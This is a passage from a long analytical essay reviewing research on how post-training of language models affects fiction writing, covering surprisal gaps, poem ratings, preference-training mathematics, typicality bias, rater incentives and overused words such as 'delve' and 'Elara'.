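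Sui made this comparison with 28 models, on *New Yorker* stories from 2010 to 2019 and on Tell Me a Story. At each sentence, the model received the story up to that point, wrote a continuation exactly as long as the author's next sentence, and then scored both. The prompts contained no instructions, so they were identical for base and assistant versions, unlike in the Olmo experiment. The drawback is that hardly anyone uses an assistant without giving it instructions.

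Human sentences were typically two to four times as surprising to a model as its own. Base models were already slightly above two, so much of the gap exists before post-training begins. These are the median ratios on *The New Yorker* for ten of the models:

| Model | Base | Assistant | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.18 | 3.01 | +38% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 2.19 | 2.48 | +13% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 2.15 | 2.32 | +8% |
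| Olmo 3 7B | 2.20 | 3.30 | +50% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 2.15 | 2.99 | +39% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.21 | 3.28 | +48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.21 | 3.90 | +76% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.33 | 3.60 | +55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.17 | 2.13 | −2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.12 | 2.07 | −2% |

Both parts of the ratio can change. In OLMo 2 7B, the model's own sentences became less surprising to the model after post-training (from 1.11 to 0.91), and the human authors' sentences became more surprising (from roughly 2.4 to 2.7).

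Larger models widened less within each family, most clearly in OLMo 2. But size alone doesn't prevent widening, since Olmo 3 32B widened by 39 percent despite being the same size as OLMo 2 32B and coming from the same institute. Something about the newer model's training must have made the difference, though the comparison can't show what.

Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small are the exceptions. Post-training left their ratios almost unchanged and slightly raised the surprisal they assign to their own sentences. Sui concludes that the widening is avoidable and depends on how developers train their models. That seems right for surprisal, but post-training can evidently make a story's pacing more uniform without making its words more predictable. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Llama's topic steps on *The New Yorker* became more even than those of any other model they tried.

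### What is left when another model does the scoring

A model builds its sentences from words to which it gives a fairly high probability, so their surprise scores under that model are low almost by construction. To see how much this mattered, Sui used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to score sentences from four other assistant models and from the human authors. The human sentences were still more surprising, but only by a factor of 1.02 to 1.16. Most of the two- to fourfold gap in predictability between human and model fiction therefore arises because each model was scoring its own sentences.

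Sui argues that self-scoring is still the right way to compare a base model with its assistant version, because that comparison is about how training changed the model's own probabilities. This is reasonable for the claim about variety, since a model that has become more certain of its next word will tend to repeat itself across runs. But the outside scoring didn't include any base models, so there is no evidence here on whether an independent reader would find an assistant's sentences less surprising than a base model's.

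Another of Sui's measures is less affected by the change of scorer. Llama scored each sentence twice, once after the story so far and once alone, and the difference shows how much the sentence depends on what came before. The preceding story made each token about 3.7 times as likely on average in the human *New Yorker* sentences, and between 5.6 and 6.9 times as likely in the four assistants' sentences. The assistants stayed closer to material already in the story than the human authors did.

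This reliance on context also sets fiction apart. Sui ran eight assistant models on student essays, news articles and amateur stories. The surprisal ratios were similar, at about 3.1 for essays, 3.3 for news and 3.1 for stories, but the gap in reliance on context was about a quarter wider for stories. It is less clear that post-training causes the gap, which widened significantly in only 14 of 22 comparisons between base and assistant models and narrowed in Qwen3 4B.

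Sui also tested whether a higher temperature would narrow the surprisal gap in four assistant models. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.5 barely changed the gap in OLMo 2, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. In Llama the gap closed, but only because the text became incoherent. This fits Branwen's complaint about temperature, at least within the range that people normally use.

### Surprisal and quality

Sui draws on literary theory to argue for more surprising fiction. Critics such as William Empson and Wolfgang Iser valued ambiguity and gaps that readers must fill. A model that always picks the expected continuation leaves little of either. But a sentence can also be surprising because it is confused or badly written, and surprisal alone doesn't distinguish these flaws from the qualities the critics valued.

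To check, Sui scored passages with a reward model that other researchers had trained on expert judgments of writing, and compared those scores with surprisal. The average rank correlation was 0.07 for human text and 0.11 for model text, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Even at the higher figure, surprisal accounts for only about 1 percent of the variation in how the passages rank. Sui writes in the conclusion that the gap "strongly correlates" with quality, but more accurately calls the correlation modest in an appendix.

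Sui puts more weight on the correlation's consistency than on its size. On Tell Me a Story, it was positive and statistically significant for all 28 models. For most models, quality scores for the human text in that collection peaked when surprisal was about two standard deviations above average, then fell. This is at least some evidence against the idea that surprising sentences are mostly mistakes.

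For the *New Yorker* stories, however, the correlation for human text was only 0.02, and no model showed a best level of surprisal. Sui suggests that these stories may already be near the ideal level, so more surprisal would help little. The result would be the same if surprisal had nothing to do with what makes one good passage better than another.

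## Does post-training make fiction better in any way?

Someone who wants a story written to order will nearly always do better with an assistant model. Suppose a writer wants the ferry story to run to 800 words, end on the quay at dawn, and reveal that the man in the ticket booth is Ines's brother. An assistant can follow all of these instructions from one request. With a base model, the writer has to work the plan into the text before the story and hope the continuation follows it. If the brother's name changes halfway through, the writer can ask the assistant to fix it, whereas a base model will only continue from the mistake.

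### Following a brief and holding a story together

Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3 7B Think scored 79 percent on IFEval, which tests whether models follow checkable instructions. Versions trained with only reinforcement learning, without SFT or preference training, scored 49 percent.

Assistants can also keep a long story consistent. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) compares systems for writing long fiction. The simplest one gives the model the full text so far. Human readers scored its stories at 96 out of 100 for following the prompt and 88 for the coherence of their world, but only 72 for style and creativity. These averages cover only five stories, and the readers' style scores differed by nine points on average. Still, the pattern is roughly what critics of assistants would expect.

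Revision works less well. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) compares stories written from one full brief with stories whose requirements arrived a few at a time. Over 50 matched pairs, human raters scored the full-brief stories about half a point higher for structure and for craft. In automated scoring, the full-brief stories still did better on structure when both stories met the same share of the requirements, but the piecemeal stories did better on originality. A writer who keeps adding requirements may therefore get a less well structured, though possibly more original, story.

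Neither study included a base model, so the results don't show how much of this competence post-training added. Post-training almost certainly added most of the ability to follow a brief. Its contribution to coherence is less clear, since a larger base model would also be more coherent.

### Which poems readers preferred

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the Llama 3.1 base model with Meta's assistant version and three versions from the Tülu 3 project, one trained with SFT, one with DPO, and one with the full recipe, which includes reinforcement learning. They had people compare creative writing from only the base model, Meta's assistant and the full Tülu 3, all with 70 billion parameters.

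Each model received a plain request for a four-line poem on an everyday topic. West and Potts took five random poems from each model on coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. Crowd workers on the platform Prolific then compared poems in pairs. Some judged which was more original, others which was more pleasant, and others which they preferred. With 60 comparisons for each topic and quality, there were 720 in all, and a statistical model turned them into 12 rankings of 15 poems. These are the numbers of rankings in which each model wrote the top poem:

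| Quality judged | Base | Meta's assistant | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Pleasantness | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Preference | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If the three models were equally original, the base model would have only about a 1 in 81 chance of winning all four originality contests. The preference wins are spread too evenly to mean much, but the full preference ranking shows a clearer difference. The base model's poems had a median rank of 10.5 out of 15 (the middle rank is 8), the worst of the three models. Preference correlated with pleasantness (rank correlation 0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08).

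The difference is obvious in the poems. Three of the five coffee poems by Meta's assistant open with "Rich aroma fills the air", and the other two with "Steaming cup, aromatic delight". All five of its sleep poems begin with "Softly". The base model's winning coffee poem is about adenosine and has the line "Stimulate; neurotransmitters go insane".

I would not call that a good poem, and the raters' idea of originality may have been fairly thin.

 

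The two assistants wrote 10 of the 15 poems in each ranking, all in much the same style, so almost any other style would have stood out. The base model's most original sleep poem addresses sleep as "thy" and could pass for minor nineteenth-century verse. Each poem appeared in only about eight comparisons per ranking. West and Potts kept sampling until they had enough poems of the right length, so the rankings did not penalize a model for failing to write four lines.

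### Other human ratings are scarce

Karouzos and colleagues report that assistants' stories won 97 percent of comparisons with the base model's, as judged by an AI model, GPT-4.1 mini. That judge might favour Olmo 3 Instruct, which learned partly from GPT models' answers, but Olmo 3 Think learned from two other companies' models and did as well. A bigger worry is that the base model ran at a temperature of 0.6 instead of its recommended 1.0, because base models tend to repeat themselves at low temperatures. The versions that skipped SFT and preference training kept nearly all of the base model's variety, but won only about half of their comparisons with it. In this family, the stories seem to have improved and lost variety together.

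*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found the same trade-off in Llama 3 8B on open-ended chat requests. Out of ten answers to the same request, the base model gave about eight that differed in meaning, and the assistant gave fewer than three. A reward model scored the base model's answers at 1.3 on average and the assistant's at 7.6.

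They then had the two models write together. The assistant supplies the punctuation and formatting. The base model chooses any other word for which its top choice has a low probability, which suggests that many continuations would do, and the assistant chooses the rest. Four expert annotators rated the quality of the mixed answers at 4.0 out of 5 on one set of requests, against 2.8 for the assistant alone, and at 3.8 against 3.4 on another. The reward model had scored the mixed and assistant-only answers about equally, so its scores didn't reflect something that people liked. The annotators didn't rate the base model alone, and they judged answers to general requests, not stories. But their ratings are evidence that an assistant's prose can improve when the base model chooses some of the words.

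Later stages of post-training can help too. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), a single reader compared very short stories from two versions of a Llama model without knowing which version had written each. The reader preferred stories from the version trained by reinforcement learning to those from the SFT version 72 percent of the time. The reinforcement learning specifically rewarded stories that made sense and reached an ending.

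None of these studies had people compare whole short stories by a base model and its assistant version. The best evidence from human readers still comes from 60 four-line poems.

### Newer assistants write better

Some critics have changed their minds as the models improved. In *AI Can't Write Good Fiction*, Justis Mills (2025) complained that stories by DeepSeek and OpenAI models took the most obvious option at every level, from plot to metaphor. When asked for a story that a leading flash fiction magazine might accept, DeepSeek's model wrote about grief and represented it with a shadow. Three months later, Claude 4 Opus wrote Mills a very short story about a burnt-out woman who skips work and goes to a farmers' market with her partner. Mills thought a decent literary review might accept it.

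The prompt had changed as well as the model. Mills had told Claude to avoid clichés, be subtler than it thought it could, and trust the reader. Another reader gave the same prompt to Claude 3 Opus, then over a year old, and saw little difference, though Mills saw a very large one. Mills still expected a base model to do better than the chat product.

In October 2025 the fiction writer Tomás B. gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 everything he had written and asked for a story in the same vein. In *Experiments With Sonnet 4.5′s Fiction*, he calls the result "good enough to be mildly dispiriting" and says its humour is much better than that of earlier models. One reader replied that the story sounded like Claude, not like him.

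Verdicts from 2026 are only slightly warmer. The Common Reader's *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest* calls the AI-written entries not slop but "not especially good", and adds that much human fiction is no better. Branwen would not be upset to have read the best entries, and thinks careful editing could make them worth rereading. According to a commenter in *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results*, a discussion started by the user networked, the rules allowed only a single prompt and no editing. Another commenter compared the entries with new stories in Clarkesworld and Granta and found the entries full of clichés and metaphors.

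Judges may rate AI fiction more favorably when they don't know that AI wrote it. In May 2026 the Commonwealth Foundation announced the five regional winners of its short story prize, and Pangram, which sells an AI detector, flagged three of the stories as showing strong signs of AI. The Argument's *The literary world is sleepwalking into an AI disaster* cites a test in which the detector wrongly flagged at most one human text in 200. If the flags are right, experienced literary judges chose stories containing prose by AI assistants, though the detector can't show how much a person selected or rewrote.

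The newest assistants are not the worst writers, even though developers do far more post-training than they did in 2022. This doesn't show that post-training is harmless to fiction, because newer assistants also have larger or better-trained base models, newer data, and often training to reason before they answer. If better pretraining added three points to a story's rating and heavier post-training took one away, each new assistant would write better than the last but worse than it could have. The only way to separate these effects is to compare the assistants with their base versions, which are rarely public.

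### A lost ability or a changed default

Post-training might destroy a model's ability to write certain kinds of fiction, or it might only change what the model writes by default. Branwen has expressed both views. *Generative AI mode collapse* describes the loss of variety as "damage" that cripples creative writing. *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop* blames people for accepting the default, and recommends writing better prompts, searching through many outputs and choosing strictly among them.

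If post-training has removed the ability, no prompt will bring it back, the best of a thousand samples will still be worse than the base model's best, and restoring it will take about as much training as teaching it did. If post-training has only changed the default, a detailed prompt or a few examples should be enough to draw the ability out, or failing that, a little further training. Some cases fall between these two. An assistant that writes the strange version of the ferry story once in a million attempts still has the ability, but shows it too rarely for any novelist to see it.

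West and Potts tested whether raising the temperature undoes the change in a model's defaults, as it should if post-training simply makes likely words likelier. They asked models for a random number from 0 to 10, and the aligned models strongly favoured 7. Raising the temperature until the aligned models' probabilities were at least as spread out as the base model's did not make their choices as even as the base model's, because much of the extra randomness went into invalid answers.

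Post-trained models can give more varied answers when asked for several at once. When West and Potts asked for ten random numbers in one reply, the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 spread its choices more evenly than the base model did, although it repeated numbers less often than a truly random process would. A writer might similarly get more variety by asking for ten different openings at once than by asking for one opening ten times.

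Examples in the prompt are a more direct test, and assistants seem to have lost some of their ability to follow them. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between examples that draw out a skill the model already has and examples that steer it towards something unfamiliar, such as one person's opinions or style. On ordinary skills, the assistant versions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama used examples about as well as the base versions or better. On the steering tasks, they were significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in only 7. Few of these tasks involved fiction, but the distinction suggests that an assistant could imitate Hemingway and still struggle to match an unpublished writer whose stories are all in the prompt, which is much the same as what Tomás B.'s reader noticed.

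Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss of variety is in the model's weights and that changes made when the model is used can't fix it alone. When they stopped Olmo 3 Think from reasoning before it answered, its output stayed just as uniform on most tasks, though variety rose slightly in story writing. This rules out the reasoning step as the main cause. But training may have only changed the model's default output, which would also be a change in the weights, and they did not test whether richer prompts could restore variety.

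Wang and colleagues cite earlier findings that a base model and its assistant version agree on most next words, and that a small share of the assistant's words is enough to bring a base model's answers close to the assistant's level. This suggests that post-training leaves most of the base model's knowledge intact. But a few words can change the course of a story. If the assistant makes the man in the ticket booth smile and the base model makes him lock the door, the two models may agree on nearly every later word and still produce different stories.

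The best evidence that models can recover the ability to write well comes from further training. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, expert readers, unlike general readers, strongly preferred human passages to those from assistants that had only been prompted. That preference disappeared after the models were trained on an author's books. This is consistent with post-training having changed how the models write by default, but it doesn't prove it, because the further training might have taught them something they never knew.

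## Why would training on preferences narrow a model's prose?

Li and colleagues had Olmo write five endings to the same story and found that preference training cut the variation in style among them by more than half. Some loss of variety follows from the mathematics of the training, even when the raters have good taste. The raters' habits and the way companies collect their ratings probably add to it.

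### How a reward reshapes the probabilities

Reinforcement learning trains a model to maximize the average reward its texts earn. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that if this were the only goal, the model could achieve it by writing the single highest-scoring text every time. The KL penalty counteracts this by lowering the reward as the model's output probabilities move away from those it had before this training.

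Let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the starting model gives to a text *y*, *q*(*y*) the trained model's probability for the same text, *r*(*y*) the reward, and *b* the strength of the penalty. Training maximizes the average, over the texts that the trained model writes, of

*r*(*y*) − *b* × log(*q*(*y*)/*p*(*y*))

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof of what the best *q* looks like. The probabilities must add up to one, and at the optimum no small shift of probability from one text to another can raise the average. It follows that log *q*(*y*) equals log *p*(*y*) + *r*(*y*)/*b* plus a constant, so

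*q*(*y*) is proportional to *p*(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/*b*)

DPO aims at the same optimum.

Suppose the ferry story has three possible openings with starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Raters give them rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and *b* is 0.25. The formula multiplies the starting probabilities by about 54.6, 7.4 and 1. After rescaling, the probabilities are 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01. The least popular opening drops from one story in five to about one in 150, although the raters may have found it only a little worse. With *b* at 0.1, the favourite would begin 99.6 percent of stories.

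The formula favours the openings that raters score higher, whether they are common or rare. If the raters had given the 1 to the rarest opening and the 0 to the most common, the rarest would have risen from 0.2 to 0.8. If they had scored all three equally, nothing would have changed.

According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), maximizing average reward pushes a model toward collapse, and the KL penalty only counteracts this, so developers have to tune it carefully. In planning tasks, *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that variety kept falling during training without the penalty. Adding the penalty preserved some variety but lowered the model's scores on the training tasks.

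### Typicality bias

A story can open in many equally good ways, and if raters rewarded those openings equally, training would not change their relative probabilities. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters favor some of them because people also like what is familiar. They cite psychological research showing that people come to like things they have seen often and judge easily read text to be truer and better.

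They model this by adding *a* × log *p*(*y*) to the reward, where *a* is the strength of the bias and the base model's probability stands in for familiarity. The formula then contains log *p*(*y*) twice, so among equally good texts, *q*(*y*) is proportional to *p*(*y*) raised to the power 1 + *a*/*b*. If *a* equals *b*, the power is 2, and the probabilities of the three openings go from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The most common opening becomes about a third more likely, even though it is no better than the others. Halving the temperature would have the same effect on three single words with the same starting probabilities.

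To look for the bias in real ratings, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of assistant answers that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and checked whether raters found the more probable answer more helpful. The odds that an answer got the higher helpfulness rating rose by 42 to 47 percent for each standard deviation by which it was more probable, depending on which of two base models supplied the probabilities. In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was also the more probable one in roughly 54 to 62 percent of pairs.

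These results are not quite evidence about taste in fiction, because the answers are mostly ordinary assistant replies and summaries, and GPT-4 did the rating in one of the four extra datasets. Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. A correct answer in clumsy English is both less probable and less helpful, so a rater who marks it down isn't showing a bias.

The size of the effect is even less certain, because the ratings support the direction of the bias much better than its strength. The formula uses the log-probability of a whole text, but Zhang and colleagues estimated *a* from the average per token, which gave 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other. If raters respond to the average, the power for a text of *n* tokens is 1 + *a*/(*bn*). With *a* at 0.57 and *b* at 0.1, that comes to 1.006 for a story of 1,000 tokens, which would barely change a model's stories. The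 published formula gives 6.7 for the same values, which would leave little except the most typical stories.

Literary readers may not share this bias toward familiar text. In Sui's tests, a reward model trained on expert judgments gave slightly higher scores to more surprising passages, and the preferences of the crowd workers who ranked poems for West and Potts had almost no link to originality. If companies recruit raters who do have the bias, collecting more ratings won't help, because a reward model that predicted those raters perfectly would reproduce their bias, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes.

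### Asking for five stories and their probabilities

Zhang and colleagues also propose verbalized sampling, a remedy that needs no retraining. The user asks for five stories instead of one, each with its probability, and can add that every probability should be below 10 percent. They reason that a narrowed model gives the most typical response to any request, which is one stock joke if the user asks for a joke about coffee, but should resemble the range of jokes in the pretraining text if the user asks for a range. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities, its figures were close to how often each state appears in a public pretraining corpus.

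The researchers tested verbalized sampling on poems, stories and jokes, with 100 prompts for each and 30 outputs per prompt. The outputs were 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those from direct requests, as measured by similarity in meaning. One story prompt gave the opening "Without a goodbye". In the three printed examples from direct requests, a woman called Elara vanishes and Liam contemplates her side of the bed. In the examples from verbalized sampling, a friend announces by email that he is moving to Patagonia, the last star in the universe goes out, and an old DJ collapses behind his turntables.

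People also rated how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One per request | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for several jokes at once produced nearly all the gain for jokes, but this helped little with stories unless the prompt also asked for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) later compared the two approaches on simple questions with many right answers and found verbalized sampling no better than asking for all the answers together. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 93 percent of the possible answers, compared with 87 percent for verbalized sampling. The comparison included no fiction, so verbalized sampling may still have an advantage for stories, but the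 evidence for that comes from one small study.

The human raters judged only how different the outputs were. Zhang and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to score quality, and the scores were about the same as for poems requested directly, with some loss in smaller models. A writer who wants five starting points to choose from therefore has good reason to try the method. Its success doesn't prove that typicality bias caused the narrowing, because a model narrowed in some other way might also give more varied answers when asked for five. A direct test would be to train one model on ordinary preferences and another on preferences corrected for familiarity, but Zhang and colleagues leave that kind of correction to future work.

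### How companies collect preferences

Lambert has helped train several assistants. In *Why AI writing is mid*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, he blames the training process more than any single bias. Developers balance helpfulness, clarity, honesty and many other goals, and they tend to sacrifice style because it is hard to measure. Training picks up length and flattery much more easily, even though nobody set out to reward them.

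He also argues that designing for an average user suppresses quirks. In an invented example, three readers compare four endings to the ferry story, one consoling and three strange in different ways. Each reader loves a different strange ending, puts the consoling one second and dislikes the other two. The consoling ending is nobody's favourite, but it beats each strange one by two votes to one. A standard reward model turns those odds into a reward gap of log 2, or about 0.69. If the four endings began equally likely and *b* is 0.25, the formula makes the consoling ending 16 times as likely as each of the others, so it closes 84 percent of the stories.

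This effect requires only that readers disagree, even if none of them is biased towards the familiar. The remedy also differs from that for typicality bias. Training a separate model for each reader would help, but finding better raters wouldn't, since these three may all have superb taste.

Real raters also work under time pressure. Good writing often takes longer to read, and Lambert notes that the people who make training data are often paid per item. A rater paid this way who stops to reread a dense paragraph earns less per hour than one who picks the clear answer and moves on. Lambert gives no figures, so the size of this effect is unclear, but per-item pay clearly gives raters a reason to favor prose that is easy to read.

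The instructions raters receive can be a bigger problem than their pay. For an essay in *The Atlantic* in March 2026, Sun interviewed a "Writing Evaluator" for Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. The job included counting exclamation marks to assess tone and grading fan fiction on its "factuality". Both measures make some sense for a business email or a news summary. For fiction, a factuality score is at best noise, and at worst it rewards stories for inventing less. This is one worker's account, so it can't show how common such rubrics are.

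Sun thinks this is the easiest of the problems to solve, because companies could have experts write the rubrics. Her example is a list of 14 criteria for short stories that Tuhin Chakrabarty, a computer scientist, developed with literary agents, professors and creative writing students. One criterion is whether a story's turns are both surprising and appropriate. She reports strong agreement among the judges who used the list. That seems too hopeful, since the list is the Torrance rubric and experts using it agreed only moderately, though it would still be a better guide to fiction than counting exclamation marks.

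The last training-related item on Lambert's list is neutrality. Developers train assistants not to express strong opinions on sensitive subjects, and he thinks the best writing openly takes a view. He guesses that the best writer relative to its intelligence was Sydney, the early Bing chatbot, which had plenty of opinions. Microsoft quickly shut it down after it behaved erratically with users.

Some evidence suggests that using language models makes people's own writing more neutral. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports a user study in which heavy use of a language model led to nearly 70 percent more essays that stayed neutral on the question they were supposed to answer. Heavy users were also more likely to say that the result was less creative and not in their own voice. This finding may not apply to fiction, since a novel doesn't need a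 thesis. The study also measured a different kind of neutrality from the one Li and colleagues measured in Olmo's stories, where a sentence was neutral if the classifier found no emotion in it. A narrator can express strong emotion without taking a position.

### Causes outside the preference data

Preference data can't directly explain variety that a model loses before preference training starts, and some models lose a great deal by then. Zhang and colleagues used direct requests to measure the variety of poems from Tülu 3 70B at each stage. The score was 45.4 percent for the base model, 20.8 after SFT and 10.8 after DPO. Each stage roughly halved the score, but SFT caused the larger absolute drop. Karouzos and colleagues found that almost all of the loss in Olmo 3 Think happened at SFT.

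Other results point to preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After alignment, all the sampled answers meant the same thing for 40 to 79 percent of the questions in a test of truthfulness, though agreement is less of a fault there than in fiction. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* may explain why the findings conflict. In its experiments, SFT had no built-in tendency to narrow a model's output. Whether variety rose or fell depended on the model and the dataset, and some fine-tuned models were more varied than the data they were meant to match. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) also attributes the narrowing to SFT data with too little variety, and reports that the problem gets worse in larger models.

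Much SFT data now comes from other assistants, which makes the causes harder to separate. If an assistant has already learned to use familiar openings, a new model trained on its answers will learn them too, before any rater has seen the new model's work. *Diverse Preference Optimization* warns of this effect, and researchers have traced at least one cluster of stock story elements to particular post-training documents. Typicality bias could therefore indirectly cause part of the loss of variety at SFT. Testing this would require fine-tuning two copies of one base model on the same prompts, one with answers written by people and the other with answers written by an assistant.

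The chat format may also narrow the output. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues tested story completion among other tasks and found that the markers separating the user's turn from the model's significantly restrict what the model writes. The Olmo experiments support this indirectly, because a plain instruction alone made the base model's style much less varied. Some of the narrowing that seems to come from preference training may therefore come from how the model is prompted.

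Decoding settings are the weakest of the rival explanations. Yun and colleagues found that the narrowing persists at high temperatures. Zhang and colleagues varied the temperature from 0.4 to 1.4 for two commercial models, and verbalized sampling kept its advantage throughout. If low temperatures had caused the sameness, raising them should have removed most of that advantage. In West and Potts's random-number tests, a higher temperature also failed to restore the base model's evenness.

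Training for mathematics, code and reasoning could harm prose in a different way. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) suggests that such training is one reason recent models write so densely. The study found that leading models' writing had more rare word sequences, verbs made from nouns, and inanimate subjects than paraphrases of the same content. A bias towards familiar text would be unlikely to produce rare word sequences, so at least this fault seems to need another explanation. The study looked mainly at conversations, though, and found smaller effects in essays.

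A base model and its assistant version share the same pretraining text, so that text can't explain the differences between them. It might help to explain the gap in surprisal that Sui found even in base models, since so much of it explains things instead of telling stories. Even Books3, a collection of pirated books that Meta used to train Llama, is about two-thirds nonfiction, according to an estimate quoted by Elkins (2026) in *The AI-Fiction Paradox*, though that still leaves about 60,000 works of fiction.

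Two broader explanations also do little to explain why an assistant would write worse than its own base model. Elkins argues that a model which commits to its words one after another will struggle to write a plot whose turns surprise the reader and later seem inevitable. Sun's third reason for bad AI prose is that good writing draws on lived experience. These may be good reasons why no model writes like a great novelist, but base models also write word by word and have no lived experience. Elkins treats safety training, instruction tuning and preference training as hypotheses too, because the older experiments with fine-tuned models and the newer ones with chatbots differ in almost every way.

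Commercial priorities also help to explain why developers leave these mechanisms in place. Lambert writes in *Why AI writing is mid* that no company will give up performance in mathematics or code for slightly better prose. His example is OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which by most accounts had only light fine-tuning and wrote a little better than its peers. OpenAI withdrew it soon after launch because it was slow and uneconomic. In a later Interconnects essay, *I wrote an AI textbook*, he no longer thinks developers simply ignore writing. He finds it a hard problem that lacks good training data, and suspects models are getting worse at writing inspiring prose as companies refine them into tools.

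## Does preference training cause the overused words, names and phrases?

A model overuses a word if it writes the word far more often than people do in comparable text. Researchers measure overuse by dividing the model's rate by the human rate. "Elias" occurs 2,428 times per million words in one large sample of stories by current assistants and 2.7 times per million in English-language novels published between 2007 and 2021, a ratio of about 900.

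Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, computed such ratios for 2,000 pieces that Google's Gemma 3 12B wrote from Reddit story prompts. The ratio was 2,882 for "shimmered", 2,043 for "stammered" and 85,513 for the name "Elara". For phrases, with common words removed, it was 1,192 for "heart hammered ribs" and 731 for "voice trembling slightly".

The largest ratios are the least reliable because the human rates they are divided by are close to zero. People rarely write "Elara", so a few more uses in the human text would greatly lower its ratio. The human rates for single words also came from a general word list. Characters in novels stammer more than people in news reports do, so part of the ratio for stammered words reflects genre. Paech and colleagues compared the phrases with Reddit stories and Project Gutenberg books, which is a fairer comparison.

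### "Delve" and the raters

A high ratio doesn't show which stage of training caused the overuse. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), the linguist Tom Juzek and the philosopher Zina Ward looked for the cause in scientific English, where "delves" became 68 times as frequent in biomedical abstracts between 2020 and 2024. They identified 21 words that had spread without an obvious reason and that ChatGPT also overused. These words were much rarer in news, Wikipedia and other likely training text than in ChatGPT's abstracts. A collection of English from around the world did not support the popular theory that "delve" came from raters who speak Nigerian English.

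That left fine-tuning and human feedback as possible causes. ChatGPT's abstracts were about as predictable as human ones for Llama 2's base version, but clearly more predictable than human ones for its chat version. However, when 201 people in India compared abstracts with and without the overused words, they showed no significant preference overall. They preferred the version without them when the other version had "delve" in its first sentence.

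In a larger follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) gave the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B the first halves of 9,853 abstracts and had each write the rest. The Instruct version used "nuanced" 84 times as often as the base version. It used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did, and 813 of those were also more frequent than in the real second halves. So in this model, the overuse appeared at some point during post-training.

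To test whether raters like these words, Juzek and Ward had the Instruct model write hundreds of versions of the same abstracts. They scored each version by its overused words, giving the most weight to those whose use had grown most. After removing any version with "delve" or another notorious word, they chose 30 pairs of similar length, each with one high-scoring and one low-scoring version. They recruited 400 people in the Global South, where developers often hire raters, and kept 4,039 ratings after excluding careless participants. Participants chose the version with more overused words 52.4 percent of the time.

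The evidence for this is weaker than Juzek and Ward claim in calling it highly significant. Their main test treats all the ratings as independent, although each participant rated up to 20 pairs. Their second test allows for differences between participants and pairs, but it checks only whether the share is above zero, not above one half. Its standard error works out at about 1.6 percentage points, so the preference is only about 1.5 standard errors above an even split. When the high-scoring version contained "nuanced", the most overused word, participants preferred that version only 46.6 percent of the time.

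Even if the preference is real, it seems too small to explain the overuse alone. Odds of 52.4 to 47.6 correspond to a reward gap of about 0.1. With a KL penalty of strength 0.1, preference training would in theory make the high-scoring version about 2.6 times as likely as the other, and that version contains many of the overused words at once. An 84-fold rise in a single word would require a much stronger preference, a much weaker penalty or a contribution from SFT.

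It's also unclear how much of this applies to fiction, because both experiments used only scientific abstracts. Juzek and Ward suggest that hurried raters may treat certain words as a sign of quality when they skim unfamiliar text. Hurried raters of fiction might well do the same with a word like "shimmered".

### A phrase that raters like

Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, studied "rather than" in research papers on language technology, where it was seven times as frequent in 2026 as in 2019. They tested whether answers containing the phrase were preferred in four collections of preference data. In the two rated by people, these answers had 24 and 37 percent higher odds of being preferred, after controlling for length. In the preference data for Tülu 3, which GPT-4o rated, the odds were 9 percent higher. Four reward models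 also scored sentences higher with their "rather than" clause than when that clause was replaced by a different one of the same length.

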